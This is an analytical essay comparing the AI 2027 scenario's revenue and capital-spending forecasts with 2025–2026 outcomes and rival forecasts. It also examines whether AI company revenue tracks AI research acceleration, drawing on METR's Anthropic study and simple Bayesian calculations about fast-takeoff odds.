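For 2026, which forecast was more accurate depends on which company represents OpenBrain. The scenario was closer to OpenAI's figures because Dean assumed that growth would slow a little, and OpenAI's did. The baseline was closer to Anthropic's gross figures. Scoring the scenario against Anthropic gives it its best pace multiplier but removes most of its advantage over a simple trend.

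Extrapolating from a slightly different baseline gives almost exactly the scenario's figures. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI's run rate was $8 billion in March 2025 and roughly tripling each year. At that rate, it would reach about $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026, the figures the AI Futures Project gives for OpenBrain. The team's revenue forecasts through 2026 therefore match a continuation of the trend at the time, whatever reasoning went into them.

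### The AI Digest survey

Most forecasters didn't follow the trend, although it was easy to see. AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyze the answers, describes the respondents as fairly junior people who took AI very seriously. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

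Respondents to one question forecast the sum of the "publicly reported annualized revenues" of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by December 31, 2025. The median answer was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the question, which gave the three companies' current combined revenue as $4.7 billion but used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Some respondents might also have confused annualized revenue with a full year's sales, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used a full year's sales.

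The respondents could have forecast more accurately by extrapolating from the numbers in the question. OpenAI's run rate had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and the same growth rate would bring it to $18 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's had risen from $100 million in September 2023 to an expected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and the same growth rate would bring it to about $6 billion a year later. The total of roughly $24 billion is a fifth below the outcome, while the respondents' forecast was too low by half.

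Nine forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus did only slightly better when asked the same question in February 2025 (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2025). Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, and their combined forecast gave only a 25% chance of a total above $26.2 billion.

*AI 2027* was clearly more accurate on revenue than the survey, since it forecast $18 billion for OpenBrain alone and the survey forecast $16 billion for three companies. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* makes the same comparison. But *AI 2027* came out at least ten weeks after the survey closed, when OpenAI had already reached about $8 billion. The survey's median implies that revenue would grow roughly 2.5 times a year from the outdated starting figure, compared with about three times a year in the scenario, so the two forecasts differed less in expected growth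 than in dollars.

The same respondents predicted scores well on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%. They expected 88% on a test of fixing real software bugs, and the result was 81%. They underestimated revenue but overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

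### Ajeya Cotra's answers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, came third in the survey despite greatly underestimating revenue. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed the answers she had registered on December 13, 2024. She called her revenue forecast of about $17 billion "much too bearish" and said she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

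Cotra first thought she had misread the question, because her forecast of $17 billion was close to the companies' actual sales over 2025. She then realized that she had probably multiplied an outdated starting figure by a growth rate, so she hadn't confused the units. Her forecast was almost four times that starting figure. The same growth from a better starting figure, $6.4 billion, would have given about $24 billion, which supports her view that she would then have been only somewhat too low.

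She forecasts a combined run rate of $110 billion for the same three companies in December 2026, with a 60% chance that it falls between $60 billion and $300 billion. She describes this as about a fivefold increase, the growth she believed had occurred in 2025. But $110 billion is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed her median by the end of October, with a combined run rate of $131 billion, or about $118 billion net. The naive baseline, which assumes that 2025's growth repeats, looks better here too. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run rate grew 4.7 times in 2025, to $30 billion. The same growth in 2026 would bring it to $141 billion, which they would reach if OpenAI stayed at $50 billion and Anthropic grew another 12% over November and December.

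AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and added a question on revenue. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey closed on January 25, before Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in one quarter. The revenue question can't be scored until the end of December, but respondents who reasoned as Cotra did will have forecast too low again.

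Unlike in 2025, she underestimated both revenue and AI abilities in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated in August that AI was reaching the abilities she had listed 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

### FutureSearch's forecast for mid-2027

A month after *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch made the most detailed independent forecast of OpenAI's revenue. Its median forecast was $39 billion for mid-2027, up from $8 billion in March 2025, which implies that growth would slow from tripling to doubling each year.

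Prices for access to AI models were falling quickly, and customers could switch suppliers easily. Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, was building competing models, and OpenAI had lost many senior researchers. In FutureSearch's pessimistic case, revenue would peak in 2026 and then decline. Its optimistic case depended on AI agents that could replace workers, which it called a highly uncertain bet.

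OpenAI passed $39 billion during the third quarter of 2026, about nine months earlier than FutureSearch had forecast. FutureSearch correctly saw that growth depended on agents but gave them too little weight. In June 2026 it marked the forecast as superseded and kept the page as a record. The outcome could still fall inside the original 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion, because OpenAI would have to grow 40% by the end of June 2027 to exceed that range.

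The new forecast, FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* (2026), has a median of about $95 billion for the same date and an 80% interval of $64 billion to $144.5 billion. Tripling every year from March 2025 also gives $95 billion. FutureSearch rejected this simple trend in 2025, but after 18 months of evidence its median forecast matches the trend.

The new median may be too high. It is based on OpenAI's run rate reaching $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026 and then growing 20–25% a quarter. If OpenAI instead ends the year at the $50 billion it reported for November, the same growth would bring it to $72 billion to $78 billion by the end of June 2027.

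### The companies' own projections

Companies know their orders and prices, so their projections should be hard to beat. OpenAI's was the most accurate for 2025. FutureSearch reports that in spring 2025 the company expected $12.7 billion in sales, which was closer to the $13 billion outcome than Dean's forecast of $14 billion or the naive forecast of $13.7 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic initially set their 2026 goals too low. Lee (2025), in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, cites a leaked OpenAI document with a goal of $30 billion in sales, and OpenAI is now on course for about $35 billion. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic aimed to nearly triple its run rate during 2026, which would take it from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $26 billion. Anthropic had passed that level by early April. Lee gave an 80% chance that both companies would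 meet their goals, and both will.

Epoch AI compared the companies' revenue plans for 2026 with their past growth. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, but OpenAI reportedly planned for about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for at most 4 times. OpenAI's revenue then grew 2.5 times in eleven months, closer to its plan, while Anthropic's grew 9 times in ten months, closer to its trend. Epoch AI had also found weak statistical evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7 times a year since July 2025, but growth accelerated within months.

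Some of the plans were ambitious, such as OpenAI's target of a $70 billion run rate for the end of 2026. A company raising money has reasons both to set a goal it can beat and to promise fast growth, so its projections can be too low or too high.

OpenAI's long-range plan has revenue growing much more slowly than the scenario does. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) attributes that figure to a person familiar with the matter. Reaching $280 billion in 2030 from $35 billion in 2026 would take growth of about 68% a year, whereas Dean has OpenBrain's sales tripling in 2027.

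### Banks and capital spending

Dean's spending forecast was better than those of professional analysts. In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027*, UBS (2025) expected the world to spend $360 billion on AI infrastructure that year and $480 billion in 2026. By November it had raised these figures to $423 billion and $571 billion (UBS, *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*, 2025). Its revised 2026 forecast was still below the one Dean had made seven months earlier.

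Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) shows that analysts underestimated the hyperscalers' capital spending two years in a row. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average estimate implied growth of about 20%, but spending grew by more than 50% each year. The table applies different growth rates to Dean's $270 billion estimate for 2024. His figures imply that spending on AI data centers was $110 billion in 2023, so it grew about 2.5-fold in a year.

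| Forecast of worldwide AI spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | $400 billion | $600 billion |
| UBS, May 2025 | $360 billion | $480 billion |
| UBS, November 2025 | $423 billion | $571 billion |
| 20% growth a year, the analysts' estimate | $324 billion | $389 billion |
| 50% growth a year, roughly the hyperscalers' 2024 growth | $405 billion | $608 billion |
| 2.5 times a year, Dean's own figure for 2024 | $660 billion | $1.6 trillion |
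| Estimated outcome | $420 billion to $510 billion | $690 billion to $1 trillion |

With UBS's May forecast as the baseline, Dean's skill is 0.3 to 0.7 for 2025 and 0.3 to 0.6 for 2026. Some of this skill comes from the forecasts' different starting points. UBS's figures imply spending of $225 billion in 2024, $45 billion less than Dean's, perhaps because they define AI spending differently. Over the two years, UBS expected spending to grow 2.1 times and Dean 2.2 times, so their growth forecasts differed much less than their totals.

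Dean also did better than the naive baseline of repeating 2024's 2.5-fold growth, which gives totals that are far too high. For 2026, though, that baseline would be slightly closer if the true figure were near $1 trillion. He did no better than a baseline of 50% growth, which gives almost identical numbers. However, he based his forecast on an estimate of how many chips the industry could make, which is a better reason to believe it than a growth rate alone.

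The trend again predicted capital spending better than analysts did in 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70% a year since 2023, which would bring it to $770 billion in 2026. In December 2025, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $527 billion. By August 2026 they expected $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs. The companies also underestimated their own spending. The combined plans of the four largest rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $735 billion in July, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

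Goldman Sachs suggested in December, based on the size of earlier technology booms, that spending could exceed the analysts' estimate by as much as $200 billion. The resulting upper figure, about $727 billion, was much closer to the outcome than the analysts' estimate was.

### What one good extrapolation proves

The scenario's financial forecasts were more accurate than those most experts made at around the same time, but so was simply extending the trend. Dean and his colleagues deserve credit for trusting the trend when the survey's respondents, UBS and FutureSearch all expected growth to slow. That took judgment, because growth nearly always slows as companies get larger, and a forecaster who predicts no slowdown every year will eventually be wrong.

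We can't tell from one success whether a forecaster had good judgment or was lucky, though. Aschenbrenner also extended a revenue trend, at a slightly steeper rate, and missed. If several forecasters extend a trend at slightly different rates, one of them will probably be close, and readers will remember that one.

Doing well on many different questions is better evidence of forecasting skill. Two of the scenario's authors took part in the first AI Digest survey under their own names. Thomas Larsen came 16th of 413 and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, both in the top tenth. But Eli Lifland, who reported the ranks, says the project's staff did especially well on a cybersecurity test and on public opinion, not on revenue. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on a test of AI research ability, where they expected faster progress than occurred. That error matters more for a scenario about AI taking over AI research.

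The trend and the scenario diverge in 2027. Tripling from March 2025 gives a run rate of about $137 billion at the end of October 2027, while the dashboard gives OpenBrain $191 billion for that month. If the leading company reaches $191 billion on time, its revenue will be at a level that neither the naive baseline nor any rival forecast predicted as the likely outcome.

### Counting one success several times

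Anthropic's growth in 2026 made several of the scenario's forecasts come true. The company's run rate passed both $50 billion and $55 billion, its sales passed $35 billion and then $45 billion, and investors valued it at close to OpenBrain's $2.5 trillion. Counted separately, these are five successes, but they all depend on customers buying far more of one company's product.

Suppose each of five forecasts had a 30% chance of coming true. If they were independent, all five would come true about once in 400 tries, so predicting them all correctly would look like skill. If they all depended on the same event, they would come true together 30% of the time, and the forecaster may have been lucky just once.

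When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, seven of the 15 numerical ones were about compute, so a simple average would have given compute nearly half the weight. Across all 15, the mean pace of progress was 75% of what the group had predicted, and the median was 84%. The group instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%. It chose this method partly because it considers compute less central to how fast AI is progressing.

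The same grouping works for the money forecasts. One group covers run rates and yearly sales, another covers data-center spending and compute in use, and a third covers valuations and the stock market. These groups aren't fully independent either, because AI companies' revenue helps pay for the hyperscalers' data centers and investors consider both when they set share prices. The money forecasts therefore count as at most three independent forecasts.

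## Whether revenue shows how capable AI is

In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from AI that can do AI research. Revenue measures how much customers pay for the products a company chooses to sell. Research ability and revenue are related, since a model that programs well is useful to both Anthropic's customers and its researchers. But either can grow without the other, so the scenario's revenue forecast could be right even if its forecast of AI's research ability is wrong.

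In the scenario, revenue seems only loosely connected to capability. AI research uplift rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 50 in September 2027. Over roughly the same period, OpenBrain's run rate rises from $55 billion to $191 billion, or about 13% a month, compared with 9.8% during 2026. Revenue growth therefore increases only a little in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's real run rate grew almost twice as fast, at about 25% a month in the first ten months of 2026, though its research uplift was far below 50.

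### Revenue without ability, and ability without revenue

A company's revenue is its number of customers, times how much each of them uses, times the price. An AI company could triple its revenue in a year without any change in what its model can do, if more firms finish their legal reviews and sign up, the staff of existing customers get into the habit of using the model, and the company starts showing advertisements to people who don't pay. Advertising already brings OpenAI about $3 billion a year.

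Customers may also pay before they know whether the product is worth it. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, and 40% reported cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An early investor in Anthropic said companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude. Saving money is only one reason to buy AI, and a company that uses it to write more software may not save anything. Still, some of the revenue in 2026 probably came from customers who had expected more than they got.

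AI can become more capable without bringing in more revenue when a developer keeps its best model for itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic announced it on April 7 but let only selected organizations use it because of its hacking ability. A model of the same class went on general sale in June. In the meantime, Anthropic's run rate rose from about $14 billion to $47 billion, mostly from customers paying for weaker models than the one its researchers used.

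Falling prices have a similar effect. If a company cuts its price by two-thirds and customers use three times as much, revenue stays the same while the AI does three times as much work. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post noted that competition could have this effect across the industry, because several companies close to the frontier would keep undercutting each other however good their models became. OpenAI was cutting prices and releasing new models when its run rate stalled in October and November, so its flat revenue in those months doesn't mean it made no progress.

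Some improvements also matter little to paying customers. OpenAI was increasingly finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, according to a report summarized in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). Earlier models already answered most everyday questions well enough. That year, the longest programming task that the best publicly tested model could finish in half of its attempts grew from 41 minutes to almost three hours. Revenue from subscriptions bought for everyday questions would have reflected very little of that improvement.

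### What the non-financial forecasts scored

The AI Futures Project's grading of its 2025 forecasts was an early test of whether money and ability move together, and in 2025 they didn't. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while all the quantitative measures together ran at about 65% of its pace. These are the main non-financial results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
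|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified, a coding test) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI can handle | Growth that leads to superhuman programmers in March 2027 | 1.04 times the forecast pace, or 0.66 times the pace on the published graph |
| AI research uplift | Steady growth during 2025 | 17% of the forecast pace |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
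| Largest single training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| Lead of the best company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate drops below a chosen level, here 80%. The two scores differ because the forecast's published graph contained an error. AI was on schedule against the corrected curve but a third too slow against the published one.

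Much of the shortfall behind the 17% score for research uplift comes from a change in the starting point. After the team wrote the scenario, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, and the team lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. For example, if the team had first put uplift at 1.2 in April and expected 1.4 by December, then decided the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2, uplift would have grown by the expected 0.2. The score would still be zero, because the December figure would equal the original April estimate. Kokotajlo made this point in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, describing the slope as similar to what the team expected, with the whole line shifted down.

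The blog argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, and that data-center construction and benchmark scores, which made up much of the 65%, are weak evidence of real-world ability. Lifland answered that nobody can observe uplift directly, so any score for it is an educated guess. Both points are right. People keep trying to infer uplift from revenue because the scenario depends on uplift and revenue is easy to observe.

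A reader of the grading post, who works with a team that builds AI agents for small businesses, told the AI Futures Project that "adoption is outrunning capability". The reader's clients care whether an agent answers the phone at 2 a.m., not how it scores on coding tests. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in February. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which delayed this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

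### Where Anthropic's money comes from

Anthropic's sales are a better test of capability than OpenAI's, because most of them come from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model. Reuters reported that usage fees brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscriptions $789 million. Rolfes's *How Anthropic makes money* (Morningstar) names the coding agent Claude Code as the biggest driver of growth. Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, almost a fifth of the company's total.

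Existing customers account for a large part of the growth. For every $100 that customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same customers were spending roughly $900 by September 2026, even after subtracting those who had cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900. The two figures overlap, since a firm that goes from $12,000 to $108,000 joins the $100,000 group without Anthropic finding a new customer. These large customers paid $26.1 billion over the 12 months, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones paid the rest, according to Sacra.

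Customers who come back and spend more have already seen what the product can do, so their spending is better evidence of its ability than a first purchase. Part of the ninefold rise probably reflects ability, because an agent that works on a job for hours uses far more paid computing than a question in a chat window, and customers wouldn't leave it running if it usually failed. But a firm can also multiply its bill by extending Claude from one team to every department, even if the model and the kind of work stay the same.

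Revenue also depends heavily on a few buyers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion, and many large clients had no long-term contracts, according to Business Today. Financial Express reports that in the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10% of revenue, but the five largest together made up about 25%. That is roughly $8.3 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue in 2025. If one of the five moved to a competitor, Anthropic could lose several percent of its revenue even in a month when Claude had improved.

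Another reader of the August post trusted revenue least of all the team's measures, arguing that much of it comes from companies' trial projects and from deals that suppliers finance. According to the prospectus, about 250 customers paid at least $10 million over the year, which counts against the claim about trials because companies rarely spend that much on an experiment. Supplier money inflates Anthropic's spending more than its sales, though it lets the company grow faster than customer payments alone would allow.

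### Why revenue is still worth watching

The AI Futures Project considers revenue and valuations "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing", which is a weaker claim than saying they measure research ability. Kokotajlo went further on Second Thoughts and called revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities".

The best argument that revenue shows capability is that payment is harder to fake than a test score. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, and the answers sometimes leak into the training data. According to a summary shared in a comment under the grading post, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified. A business that pays for bad fixes every month will eventually notice. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that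 prices are more likely to understate what AI is worth than to overstate it, because free open-source models hold them down. The Bain survey points the other way, so this claim about prices seems less certain than the argument about benchmarks.

Revenue from Claude Code is also better evidence about the scenario than revenue from advertising in ChatGPT, because programming is a large part of AI research. A company that pays for Claude Code is paying for some of the same work that Anthropic's engineers do. Coding revenue still doesn't measure many other research skills, such as choosing which experiment to run. Lifland notes that everyone agrees full automation needs skills beyond coding, but that people disagree about whether those skills would follow quickly once AI could do all the coding.

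Revenue also helps make AI more capable, because it buys compute. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, so revenue went from covering about half of those costs to covering all of them with money left over. Even if revenue were no guide to what AI can do today, it would help predict how much compute Anthropic can buy next year.

Second Thoughts agrees that people should watch revenue closely, but draws a different conclusion. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of around $60 billion, which it considers astonishingly high for a young technology but very low for AI as good as the benchmarks implied. It argues that revenue is useful because it is less impressive than the test scores, which suggests that AI is uneven, hard to fit into a business, or both. Lifland gives such difficulties little weight compared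 with the trend itself.

### Turning revenue into a measure of ability

In August the team put revenue into its forecasting model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compared the leading company's run rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was then rising by about 15 points a year. Turned around, the relationship gives an estimate of progress from revenue:

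points gained = 15 × log₁₀(revenue growth)

By this formula, Anthropic's ninefold revenue growth in the first ten months of 2026 corresponds to about 14 points, or 17 points a year, only slightly faster than the usual 15. Influences other than capability could easily distort the result. A company that doubled its revenue purely through better marketing would appear to have gained 4.5 points, almost four months of progress at the usual rate.

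The team acknowledged that its revenue method leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that a company devotes to customers, and it tried to allow for this by assuming that Anthropic's growth would soon slow. It used three methods to forecast when AI would become an "Automated Coder", so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The methods were based on revenue, the length of coding tasks, and coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes programmers. The team gave uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, whereas the team had to guess the corresponding revenue.

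All three methods gave quite similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. I find this less reassuring because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced the choice.

### A check from inside Anthropic

In November, METR published much better evidence on AI research itself. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

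The AI Futures Project converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They add that speeding up all progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs compute. So the measure that had scored worst in February was ahead of schedule by November. All the authors now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

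Anthropic's revenue growth was some evidence that AI capabilities were improving faster. Its sales took off in early 2026, a few months after METR dates the start of the acceleration. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of that revenue growth.

But the hint was weak. The team had all the revenue data through the summer, yet in August even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The acceleration is also hard to see in the products that customers could buy. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the rate of progress never changing. Only METR's data on unreleased models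 rules that out. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October, none of which could have earned it revenue directly.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up risked giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of the conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

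Google's results don't clearly support either side. Its cloud sales doubled in a year, yet in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Cloud sales are a poor guide to DeepMind's research because they include much besides its models. Anthropic is the only company that METR has examined this closely, so nobody can yet say whether faster revenue growth goes with faster research across companies.

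### How far revenue should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on this. Suppose a reader thought in April 2025 that there was a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and progress speeds up sharply. Suppose also that revenue was 70% likely to keep up with the scenario through 2026 in a world heading for a fast takeoff, and 50% likely in an ordinary world. These probabilities are made up for illustration. After seeing on-schedule revenue, the reader should believe

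P(fast takeoff) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.54 ≈ 26%

That is a rise of six percentage points. If revenue had fallen short, the chance would have dropped to about 13%.

How far the 20% should move depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.4 here. It can't be much larger, because OpenAI would have earned almost the same revenue if its earlier growth had continued without automated research. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about AI in general, that the views that do and don't expect an explosion make nearly the same predictions until AI is much stronger. Lifland objected that careful observers should find evidence before then. If he is right about revenue and the probabilities are 80% and 40%, the 20% rises to 33%.

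The other financial forecasts don't change the estimate much. Data-center spending also exceeded the scenario's forecast, which would multiply the odds of a fast takeoff by perhaps another 1.4. The stock market was far below its forecast, and counting that as a miss multiplies the odds by 0.6. Together with revenue, this puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about 23%, close to the starting estimate.

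METR's result should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff much more. If a speed-up as large as METR estimates were 40% likely by late 2026 in a fast-takeoff world and 10% likely otherwise, seeing it would raise a 20% chance of a fast takeoff to 50%. These numbers are also debatable, especially given the redactions. But the skeptical forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

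### What revenue would tell the two worlds apart

The scenario's figure for October 2027, a run rate of $191 billion, no longer works as a test. Anthropic was already at $81 billion in October 2026, so it would need to grow only 2.4 times in a year to reach that figure, far more slowly than it has been growing.

A better test compares how fast revenue would grow in each world. Suppose Anthropic's run rate would typically triple over the year in an ordinary world and grow sixfold in a fast takeoff, and that in either world the result could easily be half or twice as high. If growth follows the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of two as one standard deviation, the ratio of the two probabilities is

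ratio = (growth / 4.24)^1.44

Growth of 4.24 times is the midpoint between three and six on that scale, where revenue favors neither world. Each doubling beyond it multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Starting again from a 20% chance of a fast takeoff gives these results:

| Run rate in October 2027 | Growth in a year | Ratio | Chance of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $191 billion | 2.4 times | 0.43 | 10% |
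| $344 billion | 4.2 times | 1 | 20% |
| $500 billion | 6.2 times | 1.7 | 30% |
| About $900 billion | 11 times | 4 | 50% |

Meeting the scenario's figure exactly would therefore be evidence against a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff would be as likely as not only if Anthropic's run rate reached around $900 billion, more than any company has ever earned in a year.

The assumption that revenue grows faster in a takeoff may also be wrong. In 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and uses little of its compute to serve customers. A real company might likewise sell less than it could, because each chip would be worth more for research. If that made revenue grow at the same rate with or without a takeoff, revenue could not distinguish the two cases.

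### Measures that would do better

Uplift has an advantage over revenue because forecasters can estimate what level would correspond to full coding automation. In August, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Readers who disagree with any of the three estimates can substitute their own and recalculate the date. The same method doesn't work for revenue, because nobody knows how much a company would earn when its AI could first do all the coding.

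AI's effect on productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a coding speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and about 4 times in April 2026, and by October users of its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive. METR, which found the company as a whole moving only about twice as fast as before, considered the October answers very weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Kokotajlo argues in defense that the trend can be informative even when the level isn't, because the answers still show how fast the true figure is growing as long as staff exaggerate by the same factor each time.

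Randomized trials avoid self-reports but have become harder to run. METR's newer study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

Several other measures don't rely on people's guesses about their own productivity. Anthropic has shared a graph of how much of its research work AI does at various levels of independence, and Lifland and colleagues extended it to late 2027 for AI that can replace its best researchers. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined whether discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithms are arriving faster, and outsiders can count those discoveries themselves. The length of coding tasks AI can complete also remains useful, although the AI Futures Project expects it to get harder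 to measure as AI improves.

Companies could also publish how they divide their compute. A company whose revenue slowed while its total compute and the share used for experiments both grew would look much more like OpenBrain in 2027 than a company with record sales does. Prospectuses and quarterly reports give total computing costs, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't regularly report how they divide their compute. For now, outsiders who want to know whether AI is speeding up AI research depend on companies giving access to evaluators like METR and on how much the companies let them publish.
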